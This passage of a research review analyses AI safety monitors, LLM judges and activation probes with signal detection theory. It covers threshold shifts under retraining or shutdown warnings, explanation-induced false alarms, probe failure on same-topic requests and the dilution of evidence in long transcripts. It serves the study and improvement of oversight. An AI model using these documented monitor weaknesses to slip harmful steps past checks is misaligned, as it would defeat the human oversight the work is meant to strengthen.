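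### Consequences, rubrics and warnings

A prompt can also include the consequences of a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the same replies as safe or unsafe under different system prompts. Some prompts added a warning that models with low scores would be retrained, or that they would be permanently shut down. Others said that models with high scores would go to millions of users. The table shows the effect of the retraining warning on 150 overtly harmful and 150 harmless replies from the tests based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

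| Judge | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.0% → 94.7% | 10.0% → 7.3% | 3.03 → 3.07 | −0.23 → −0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.5% → 69.8% | 9.4% → 6.0% | 1.95 → 2.07 | 0.34 → 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7% → 82.0% | 14.0% → 12.0% | 2.19 → 2.09 | −0.02 → 0.13 |

Both rates fell for every judge, and c rose by about 0.15 with little change in d′. Across the three added sentences, c rose in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.13 on average, while the changes in d′ cancelled out. The effect is small relative to the standard error of a single c, which is about 0.1 with 150 replies of each kind. It also did not appear consistently in a second set of replies, based on the WildGuard dataset, where c fell slightly for two of the three judges. The false-alarm rates there are based on very few cases, since 2% is three replies out of 150.

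An ideal judge would flag more readily when a high score sends a model to millions of users, because a miss then does more harm. On the HarmBench replies, all three judges instead flagged slightly less readily. The largest drop was for subtly harmful replies, of which DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% without the added sentence and 23.3% with it. Its false alarm rate fell only from 9.4% to 8.1%, so its d′ for subtle harm fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, which may reflect some loss of discrimination. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a human reading it would probably not have noticed their influence.

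Changing the rubric, the written standard for what counts as unsafe, has a much larger effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. At least 99% of the flips went from unsafe to safe. Ambiguous items flipped more often than clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points, as one would expect if the threshold moved, since ambiguous items lie closest to it. But a new rubric also changes which replies should be labeled unsafe, so the flips can't show whether discrimination stayed the same.

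Hits and false alarms may rise together for reasons other than a lower threshold. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that had to decide whether documents were current and could consult both the texts and a record. Gaps in the record made them miss cases that they caught from the texts alone. When the prompt gave the record less authority or warned that it was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the cases they had missed, and Claude caught seven of eight. False alarms on harmless decoys also rose again, to about the level seen with the texts alone. The paper suggests that the judges had switched from one source of evidence to the other, which produced a pattern similar to that of a lower threshold.

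### Explanations that make overseers more suspicious

Attaching an explanation to an answer doesn't change how often errors occur or how much harm they do. Chen and colleagues tested how explanations affected their five overseers, using 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user asks for the best French restaurant in Nashville that is satisfactory on budget, food and service. The assistant recommends either Le Sel, which meets all three criteria, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The overseer also sees seven review excerpts, including one about an "$80 substandard meal for two" at Chateau West. Rejecting Chateau West counts as a hit and rejecting Le Sel as a false alarm.

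The recommendation came with one of four levels of explanation:

- no explanation
- a four-step summary
- a detailed account that claims to have checked every criterion
- the detailed account plus a claim to have re-examined one particular criterion, which is the one that the wrong recommendation violates

In half of the trials, a label on each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Every overseer judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. The pooled results without labels were:

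| Explanation | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Overseers kept catching the errors when given a confident explanation, and 98% of their hits named the criterion that the recommendation violated. But they also rejected more correct recommendations. Each step up in detail raised the odds of a false alarm by 44% (95% confidence interval 28% to 63%).

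Most of the increase came from three open-weight models. With the fullest explanation instead of none, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for qwen3-next-80b, from 53% to 75% for minimax-m2.5 and from 37% to 58% for gemma-3-27b. They rose less for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Chen and colleagues can't tell why, because the models differ in developer, size and training.

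Labels reduced false alarms in every overseer. With the fullest explanation, they cut the rate from 96% to 65% for qwen3-next-80b and from 58% to 30% for gemma-3-27b. Without labels, overseers said they raised about 60% of their false alarms because they could not tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, they no longer gave this reason. Even with labels, false alarms rose with fuller explanations, for example from 5% to 30% for gemma-3-27b. About half of the remaining false alarms came from overseers treating a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it.

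How much this matters depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. Chen and colleagues work through a case with 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Adding a detailed explanation prevents 7 misses and causes 105 extra false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If just 1% of the recommendations were wrong, a miss would have to be more than about 1,500 times as harmful.

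### Did discrimination really stay the same?

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations moved the criterion and left sensitivity intact. The rise in false alarms is well supported, since it remained when they left out any one of the 19 tasks. The evidence on sensitivity is much weaker because the hit rates were so close to 100%. Of about 285 wrong recommendations in each condition, the overseers missed four without an explanation and none with a detailed one. The log-linear correction turns a perfect hit rate into 285.5/286, so when there are no misses, z(H) depends only on the number of cases. With ten times as many cases and still no misses, d′ would be 3.3 instead of 2.7. But a true miss rate of 1% could also produce no misses in 285 cases, and d′ would then be just over 2.

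The disappearance of those same four misses accounts for about 60% of the fall in c from −0.94 to −1.58, and the extra false alarms account for the rest.

The results also fit a real loss of discrimination. A detailed explanation makes more claims that an overseer may be unable to confirm, which could make correct recommendations look worse while wrong ones look as bad as before. If the true hit rate was 99.3% throughout, d′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. As some evidence against this, the overseers missed about seven errors at the two lower levels of explanation and none at the two higher ones, counting trials with and without labels. However, each case ran three times with an identical prompt, so those seven misses may come from only a few cases.

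The uncertainty is greater for individual overseers. Their published false-alarm rates and criteria imply a value for d′, because the two standard formulas combine to d′ = −2c − 2z(F):

| Overseer | Explanation | Labels | False-alarm rate | c | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | None | No | 58% | −1.29 | 2.2 |
| qwen3-next-80b | Fullest | No | 96% | −2.05 | 0.6 |
| qwen3-next-80b | Fullest | Yes | 65% | −1.38 | 2.0 |
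| gemma-3-27b | None | No | 37% | −0.61 | 1.9 |
| gemma-3-27b | Fullest | No | 58% | −1.29 | 2.2 |
| gemma-3-27b | Fullest | Yes | 30% | −0.93 | 2.9 |

On these figures, qwen3-next-80b lost most of its discrimination when the explanation was added, but this may also be an artefact. The figures imply that it caught all 57 wrong recommendations in each condition, so z(H) was already at 2.38, the highest value the correction allows. Any increase in false alarms then lowers the computed d′, whatever the true cause. The experiment shows that this overseer became far more willing to reject, but not whether it could still tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as before. The pooled d′ of 2.68 hides this problem because pooling five overseers raises the limit on z(H) to 2.92.

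The labels probably improved the overseers' discrimination as well as moving their threshold. A label showing which restaurant a review describes is evidence about the recommendation, and the implied d′ is higher for both overseers when they have the labels. An operator who sees many false alarms from unlabelled evidence should therefore add labels before adjusting the threshold.

Confidence ratings could help answer this question by adding points to the ROC curve, though their usefulness will vary by model. Gemma-3-27b's confidence averaged 75.6 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. For qwen3-next-80b, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9. A more direct test would compare confidence in wrong and correct rejections, since a higher threshold helps only if the wrong ones have lower confidence.

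The audit did not test hidden errors. Every wrong recommendation violated a single criterion, and the review that revealed the violation was always in view. A confident explanation might still hide an error that takes effort to find. Other experiments show that judges give weight to confident claims. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a cue asserting a verdict swayed judges that inspect agents' transcripts far more than a request to check for the same thing. On four of five datasets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than matching claims of success, so it was easier to make a judge condemn good work than approve bad work, as in the restaurant audit.

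### Moving the criterion from inside the model

Dong and colleagues moved the criterion without changing the context. In their test, FlipAct, they ask a model whether using a tool would be wise in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, from −3 to 3, and the correct answer is yes for any score above zero. They then fit a curve to how often the model answers yes at each score. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the criterion. Of the 21 models with a well-measured criterion and reasoning switched off, 18 answered yes too rarely.

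To change this, Dong and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it works. On the tool-calling benchmark When2Call, steering raised the share of cases in which Mistral-Small-24B called the tool from 37% to 55% and moved c from 0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, so that the shift would last without steering. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from 2.33 to −2.11, while the slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.55, which is within the margin of error.

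Sensitivity stayed stable partly because Dong and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept it close to its original value. Results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence of this stability. The criterion, c, moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored. On the five benchmarks where AUROC could be calculated, it stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, but usually fell where a model already acted readily, in one case by about ten points. By contrast, training the models on correct answers raised their sensitivity on FlipAct and also moved the criterion.

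These experiments show that a model's readiness to act can change while its discrimination stays almost the same, but they don't show that adding an explanation or lengthening the transcript has the same effect.

A measured criterion may also include a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. Four of the 16 models they tested this way were reluctant to act mainly because they preferred to answer "no", while the other 12 were reluctant under either wording. In *Represented but misread*, swapping the order of the two answers in the prompt changed c by 0.78 on average. Anyone testing a prompted monitor should therefore ask both whether a transcript is harmful and whether it is safe, and vary the order of the answers.

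A model's criterion on one task does not reliably predict its criterion on another. Across 18 models, the correlation between criteria on FlipAct and When2Call was −0.01. The same may be true of a monitor that moves to a new kind of traffic, where a threshold that worked before can fail even on harmless cases.

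## Context that makes harmful and harmless cases harder to tell apart

In some contexts no threshold gives acceptable error rates, because harmful and harmless cases get similar scores. Suppose an agent scans a company's network for weaknesses, which is harmless if the company agreed to it. The agreement may be in an email that is not included in the monitor's input. Or the email may be in the transcript, but the monitor has not learned to use it. The monitor may also have learned to treat talk of network attacks as a sign of harm, which worked while the users were ordinary consumers but fails once a security firm becomes a customer.

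### The best that any monitor could do

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical result to set an upper limit on a monitor's balanced accuracy. For a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

balanced accuracy = ½[H + (1 − F)] = ½ + ½(H − F).

Whatever its method, a monitor that reads one transcript at a time divides all possible transcripts into those it flags and those it doesn't. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that H − F could take for any such division. It follows that

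balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV.

TV is 0 if every transcript is equally common among harmful and harmless cases, and 1 if no transcript could belong to both. For example, suppose the monitor can see only which of three commands an agent ran:

| Command | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 60% |

The best policy is to flag A and let C pass, and it makes no difference whether B is flagged. H − F is then 0.4, so TV is 0.4 and the limit is 70%. A more capable monitor could not exceed this limit, but one that also saw why the agent ran the command might.

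Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts, using a second quantity, TV_H. For a given type of monitor, such as those with only general knowledge of the world, TV_H is the largest H − F that any monitor of that type could reach.

| Part | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | ½ − ½TV | The transcript does not contain the answer |
| Knowledge | ½(TV − TV_H) | It does, but monitors of this type can't recognise it |
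| Utilisation | ½ + ½TV_H − balanced accuracy | They could recognise it, but this monitor doesn't use it |

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes a similar distinction for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. An "information gap" arises when the monitor misjudges what the model will do after that reasoning, and an "elicitation error" arises when the monitor misjudges the resulting output. The paper predicts that elicitation error is the larger problem for current models, because they have little ability to hide meaning in their reasoning.

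### When the transcript lacks the answer

Xu tested the limit on a privacy problem. A language-model service handles many customers at once, and a fault may cause it to answer one customer with another's data. The monitor sees a request, say for the delivery address on file, and the answer, then approves or blocks the answer. For each of 40 kinds of personal data, Xu listed four equally plausible values. A program drew two of them and randomly chose which one belonged to the customer. Harmless answers showed the customer's value and leaks showed the other. The two values were equally likely to be the customer's, so TV was exactly 0.

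All nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible result here because leaks looked just like harmless answers. When Xu let seven of the models answer "cannot verify", they did so only 12.6% of the time. The models differed widely in how often they blocked answers. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless answers and so must have blocked about 81% of the leaks too. A test that counted only blocked leaks would therefore rank Sonnet 4 far above Llama, though neither could tell leaks from harmless answers.

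Xu then gave the monitors more information by running each request again with other customers' data changed. If the answer changes, it depended on that data. Some monitors also received an explicit rule to block if the two values differed. The table shows average balanced accuracy:

| What the monitor had | No rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine the second run) |
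| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. A real second run helped, but mainly when the monitor also had the rule.

Replaying a request may also produce a different answer for harmless reasons. In a version where leaks could appear outside the requested value, monitors that compared only that value missed 98.6% of those leaks. Monitors told to block on any difference caught 90.4% of them but also blocked 75.7% of harmless answers.

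### When the monitor overlooks the answer

In another version, some leaks showed a value of the wrong kind, such as the blood type "O+" in place of a delivery address. TV then equals the share of leaks with such a value. When every leak had one, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that field scored 100%, while the nine language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

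Xu attributes the whole 39-point gap to utilisation, because language models know what an address looks like. In a control experiment that isolated missing knowledge instead, leaks always showed one value that Xu's program had picked from the correct list. TV was again 1, but the models could not tell from general knowledge about addresses which value the program had picked, and they averaged 49.8%.

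Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, block it if not, and otherwise approve it. For the seven models tested with and without this instruction, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. On the cases with a TV of 0, balanced accuracy went from 50.3% to 49.2%, as expected, because an instruction can't supply missing information.

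Part of this gain may come from better thresholds. For the hypothetical coding agent, whose d′ never changed, a badly placed threshold alone lowered balanced accuracy from 94.5% to 85%. Several of Xu's models gave nearly the same verdict on every case, as an extreme threshold would produce. They returned only "approve" or "block", so there are no scores for drawing an ROC curve.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) provides AUROC evidence from tests of monitors that check whether a described situation breaks a written rule. Each of its 200 templates combines two rules with two situations, so that neither the rule nor the situation alone is enough to predict the answer. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. Keeping records for 400 days then breaks the first rule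 and satisfies the second, while keeping them for 30 days does the reverse.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which do not receive the rule | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, which does | 0.535 |
| Language model, answering in one token | 0.507 |
| The same model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

The two guards in the first row lacked the deciding information, while Latent Policy Guard had it but made little use of it. In a separate test, Latent Policy Guard correctly cited the position of the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time, but replacing that clause with a permissive one changed only 7.1% of its verdicts. The language model also had the rule in both conditions, but ranked cases well only when it could reason in writing. This result comes from 40 of the 200 templates and a single prompt, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is large.

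How well a prompted model discriminates therefore depends on the model, its prompt and how much reasoning it is allowed. A probe's weights determine how it ranks a given set of activations, so improving that ranking requires fitting new weights. An instruction can change a language model's ranking without changing its weights, because it can change which evidence the model's verdict depends on. If a prompted monitor's AUROC falls in a new context, the operator can try a more specific instruction before concluding that the model can't do the task.

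One limit is that Xu knew what the leaks looked like and could name the right check, while an operator facing a new kind of attack may not. The instruction also had the monitor approve any value of the right kind, so a leaked address that looks normal would get through. Even with the instruction, 16 points of the gap remained unexplained. The nine models were also well behind those of late 2026 and had at most 40 tokens for a plain verdict, too few for much reasoning. Current models with enough tokens to reason might catch a blood type in an address field without a hint.

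### When topic stops separating harmful from harmless

A monitor can also score well by relying on a cue that happens to accompany harm. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested how probes perform when a request's topic no longer indicates whether it is harmful. Schwarz trained one probe for each of five open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Each probe's threshold was low enough to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

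The broad test used 320 other AdvBench requests and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. The harder test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic with similar phrasing. One request in a pair might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. The probes and thresholds stayed the same. Balanced error, in the last column, is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

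| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, same-topic pairs | Hit rate, pairs | False-alarm rate, pairs | Balanced error, pairs, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 23% |

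When the harmless requests also dealt with dangerous subjects, they scored nearly as high as the harmful ones. The thresholds had not changed, so false alarms rose from at most 1.2% on the broad test to between 69% and 99%, while hit rates stayed high. For Qwen 2.5 32B, d′ fell from 4.6 to about 1.1. The criterion c also fell, from 0.58 to −1.00, which could be mistaken for a lower threshold but came from the higher scores of the harmless requests.

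Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, which shows how much of the added error a better threshold can remove. Balanced error had been 1% to 3% on the broad test, but on the pairs it was 37% to 50% with the old thresholds and 23% to 33% with the new ones. By this measure, a better threshold removes between a third and a half of the added error, and the rest comes from weaker discrimination.

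The same loss can also appear as missed harmful requests. Schwarz trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations and set their thresholds by the same rule. These classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. An operator who looked only at error rates might have lowered the threshold for these classifiers and raised it for the original probes, even though both had trouble telling the same harmful and harmless requests apart.

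Vocabulary was probably one of the cues. Classifiers given only words or word fragments reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test, so recognising typical vocabulary was almost enough for that test. On the pairs, their AUROC fell to between 0.535 and 0.567. The probes did better, so they must also have used other cues. Within a pair, they gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. Many of their errors came from comparisons across topics, where a harmless request about one subject outscored a harmful request about another. As with the pooled chats and coding transcripts, a separate offset for each topic would help, but the operator would need to know how harmless requests on each narrow topic usually score.

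The activations contained information that the original probes did not use. For three of the models, Schwarz trained classifiers directly on the same-topic pairs. On held-out pairs, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 and a balanced error of 4% to 11%. They still reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 when applied unchanged to two other sets, with 120 and 217 pairs.

The new labels may not explain the whole improvement, because these classifiers also use activations from a different position in the prompt. They also may not have learned to recognise harm. A classifier given only the words reached 0.955 when trained on the pairs, and adding activations to such text-based classifiers did not measurably improve them. Language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz alone reviewed them, which may have left regularities in the wording. The new classifiers may just rely on a different cue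 that happens to work on all three sets.

Besides training on same-topic pairs, Schwarz fitted a probe to about 3,000 other labeled requests from 43 categories, using a method that adjusts for how activations vary together. Its AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold chosen on separate data, it caught 94% to 97% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 16% to 26% of harmless ones. It did much better than the original probes but still raised too many false alarms for most services.

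### Threshold shift and ranking collapse

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways a probe can fail on new data. In a "threshold shift", harmless cases score higher or lower than before, so the old threshold produces the wrong false-alarm rate. In a "ranking collapse", the probe no longer scores harmful cases above harmless ones.

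They studied models that read images as well as text. Whether a request is safe can depend on both. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled. They trained probes for two models on one benchmark of such cases, set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and applied the probes to another benchmark.

A badly placed threshold and weak discrimination occurred together. In one case, a probe for Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 91% of harmful cases on the new benchmark, but it did so by flagging most cases, including 79% of harmless ones. Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to 5%, but the probe then caught only 13% of harmful cases.

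Across all combinations of model and benchmark, resetting the threshold kept the old probes' false alarm rates between 4.2% and 5.1%, but their average hit rates were only 6% to 14%. Even the best possible threshold within the 5% limit, chosen using the correct answers, caught only 7% to 15% of harmful cases, while random flagging would catch 5%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%, but the upper end of that range is inflated because some photographs appeared in both the training and test data. With no shared images, they caught about 30% to 41%. The old probes still clearly do worse, but the new ones would miss more than half of the harmful cases.

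One likely reason for the poor transfer is that these probes read only the image. Each of the 578 images in the MSSBench benchmark is always safe or always unsafe, whatever the request, so a probe can do well by learning what the benchmark's unsafe photographs look like, without being able to recognise hazards in other photographs. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open.

The right threshold can also shift while the monitor's discrimination holds up. On a benchmark of regulatory violations, Sadhu and colleagues found that four safety guards caught few violations at the thresholds their developers had set. Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, was 0.16. A new threshold based on ten labeled pairs raised it to 0.80, because the guard already ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.91. Yet the same guard scored no better than chance when rules and situations were crossed.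 Its good ranking on the first benchmark depended on situations that sounded like violations, and a simple word-based classifier did about as well there, with an AUROC of 0.90. A successful recalibration therefore shows that a guard ranks cases well on the traffic tested, but not that it will still do so after the next change of context.

### A harder test or a different task?

Schwarz and Zhang and colleagues used new cases instead of putting the same cases in new contexts. One could object that this changes the task rather than the context, and that any monitor's AUROC would fall if the new harmful and harmless cases were more alike.

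Medical statisticians face the same problem when they apply a prediction model at a new hospital. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, recommend separating how hard the new patients are to tell apart from faults in the model. One method is to refit the model on the new patients and compare its AUROC with the original model's. If the refitted model does no better, the new patients are harder to tell apart.

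They illustrate this with a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it. In one other study the AUROC fell to 0.68, but refitting the model did not raise it, so the old model was doing as well as could be expected. In another the AUROC was 0.72, but refitting raised it to 0.79. The old model gave the wrong weights to those patients' characteristics, but its AUROC had not fallen because the mix of patients was easier to tell apart.

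The same comparison answers much of the objection. For the three models that Schwarz tested both ways, the old probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.81 on the same-topic pairs, while classifiers trained on such pairs reached at least 0.98. In the vision-language study, old probes scored 0.48 to 0.67 on the new benchmark, and probes trained on it scored 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen images. If the new cases were inherently hard to separate, the newly trained classifiers and probes would have scored poorly too. Some of the advantage in Schwarz's test may come from the different activations and from cues in the wording, but the gap is too large for difficulty alone to explain.

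An operator still needs the monitor to block harmful requests and let legitimate ones through, even if a security firm signs up and harmless traffic comes to resemble Schwarz's pairs. The exact error rates will differ, because the pairs were built to be difficult rather than sampled from real traffic.

The objection is right about one thing. These tests don't show whether a particular request becomes harder to judge when only its surroundings change.

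## How transcript length changes a monitor's scores

The simplest way to change a case's context is to make the transcript longer. An agent that deletes a company's backups does the same damage after 500 commands as after 5, but a monitor has to combine its evidence about all the commands into one verdict. How the extra 495 commands affect its errors depends on how it combines that evidence. Even if the monitor judges each command as well as before, a longer transcript can lower its discrimination (d′) and move its decision threshold (c) in either direction.

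### Averaging, maximum and attention

Probes score every token, and other monitors may score each message or tool call separately. Call these parts steps, with scores s₁ to sₙ. The simplest probes average them:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The longer the transcript, the less a single alarming step counts. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

However, each added step gives a harmless transcript another chance to contain a high score by accident.

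Attention weighting is a compromise. An attention probe learns a second score, aᵢ, for how much each step matters, and uses it to weight the average:

S = Σ exp(aᵢ) sᵢ / Σ exp(aᵢ)

Larger attention probes add up several such averages, called heads. Attention reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. If a probe gives one harmful token 1,000 times the weight of every other token, that token has about half of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 0.1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

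*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares averaging and attention with a third option, using only the last token's activations.

### One harmful step among a hundred

Suppose that scores for harmless steps are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful steps have a mean of 3 and the same spread, and the scores of different steps are independent. For a single step, d′ is 3, and a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 75% hits. Now suppose that every transcript has 100 steps and that each harmful transcript contains exactly one harmful step.

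Averaging shrinks the difference between harmful and harmless transcripts from 3 to 3/100. It also cancels out much of the noise, but the standard deviation falls only to 1/√100. Therefore

d′ = (3/100) / (1/√100) = 3/√100 = 0.3.

At the old threshold of 2.33, this monitor flags almost nothing, which is also what a much higher threshold would produce. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because at a false-alarm rate of 1% the monitor still catches only 2% of harmful transcripts.

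With the maximum, the errors go the other way. A harmless transcript avoids a false alarm only if all 100 steps score below 2.33, and a harmful one escapes only if its harmful step and the 99 others all do:

F = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

H = 1 − 0.25 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 91%

Hits and false alarms have both risen. The old threshold was too low for transcripts of this length, and the monitor had also lost discrimination. Raising the threshold to 3.72 brings false alarms back to 1%, but the monitor then catches only 24% of harmful transcripts, compared with 75% for a single step.

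| Steps | False alarms, maximum, old threshold | Hits, maximum, old threshold | Hits at 1% false alarms, maximum | Hits at 1% false alarms, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 77% | 47% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 91% | 24% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 1% |

The standard formulas for d′ describe the maximum step score poorly, because it varies more among harmful transcripts than among harmless ones. For 100-step transcripts, they give a d′ of 1.0 at the old threshold and 1.6 at the new one. AUROC falls from 0.98 for a single step to about 0.80 for 100 steps when the maximum score is used, and to 0.58 when the scores are averaged.

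A better rule for combining the scores would recover little of this loss. *Visual Search and Attention* (Verghese, 2001) explains that taking the maximum is already close to the best possible rule when the scores are independent and there is only one target. To catch 75% of harmful transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate again, the monitor would need a d′ of about 4.4 on individual steps, instead of 3.

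### When the steps are not independent

The steps of a real transcript share a topic, a user and a style, so their scores will tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that half of the variance in each step's score comes from a component that the whole transcript shares. Taking the maximum over 100 steps at the old threshold then produces 23% false alarms, compared with 63% for independent steps, and 76% hits instead of 91%. The threshold problem is much smaller, but the loss of discrimination is almost as large. At 1% false alarms, the monitor catches 28% of harmful transcripts instead of 24%. Averaging does even worse than with independent steps, with a d′ of 0.04 instead of 0.3, because it can't cancel out noise that all the steps share.

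When a transcript's steps share a noise component, the monitor can remove it by subtracting the transcript's average score from each step's score before taking the maximum. This raises the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate to about 70%. It would fail on transcripts that are harmful throughout, because subtracting the average would also remove the evidence of harm.

A step's score may instead resemble only the scores of neighbouring steps. A long transcript then has the error rates of a shorter one. For example, if 100 steps fall into ten blocks and all the steps in a block share the same noise, the error rates are those in the table for 10 independent steps.

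The example also assumes that the harmful step scores 3 on average whatever surrounds it. In a language model, the activations for a token depend on the text before it, so a long transcript could change the harmful step's score. Any resulting loss would add to the loss from combining many scores.

### The same problem in visual search

Psychologists worked out this effect for people searching for a target among distractors, such as a tilted line among lines with a slightly different tilt. People often become slower and less accurate as the number of items grows. According to an influential theory from 1980, this happens because a limited stage of attention examines items one at a time or in small groups. Under a simpler explanation from signal detection theory, the observer processes all the items at once and equally well, but each added distractor is another chance for noise to make a distractor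 look like the target.

Verghese works out the consequences for an observer who sees two displays, one of which contains a target, and picks the display with the larger maximum. The table shows the share of correct choices, or AUROC:

| Items in each display | Easy search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.778 |
| 32 | 0.996 | 0.680 |

The single-item figures correspond to a d′ of about 4.4 for the easy search and 2.0 for the hard one. Adding 31 distractors barely reduces the observer's advantage over guessing when the target stands out clearly, but it removes more than half of that advantage when the target resembles the distractors.

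In *Uncertainty explains many aspects of visual contrast detection and discrimination* (1985), Pelli had already used the same idea to explain how people detect faint patterns. The observer in his model doesn't know which of many possible signals will appear and chooses the most likely one. In *The psychophysics of visual search* (2000), Palmer, Verghese and Pavel compared three versions of signal detection theory with experiments that varied the number of items, the number of targets, response bias and other factors. They concluded that such theories can account for simple visual search without assuming any limit on capacity.

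The maximum rule has exceptions. *Comparing integration rules in visual search* describes a task in which the target could tilt either way and observers had to name the direction. As the number of items increased, accuracy fell much more than the rule predicts. Responses to different items are also not strictly independent. Verghese cites recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and cats in which surrounding texture reduced a cell's response to a stimulus by 34% on average.

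This research suggests that an AI monitor's discrimination between whole transcripts can fall as they get longer, even if it scores every step as accurately as before. With a probe, an operator can check this by comparing the scores of the same harmful steps in short and long transcripts. If those scores and the spread of the harmless steps' scores stay the same, the loss comes from combining more scores.

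### Harm that spans more than one step

The maximum did better than averaging in the 100-step example because all the evidence was in one step. If instead every step of a harmful transcript scores 0.3 on average, the average has a d′ of 3 and catches 75% of harmful transcripts at 1% false alarms, while the maximum catches 3%. In between, a harmful passage might last ten steps. A monitor can then average the scores within ten-step windows and take the highest of these averages. The table shows hits at 1% false alarms for each rule, with ten windows that don't overlap:

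| Evidence in the harmful transcript | Average | Maximum | Highest ten-step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step scores 3 higher | 2% | 24% | 3% |
| One whole window scores 1.5 higher | 20% | 13% | 95% |
| All 100 steps score 0.3 higher | 75% | 3% | 15% |

No rule is best in every row, so the choice depends on how harm appears in the transcripts.

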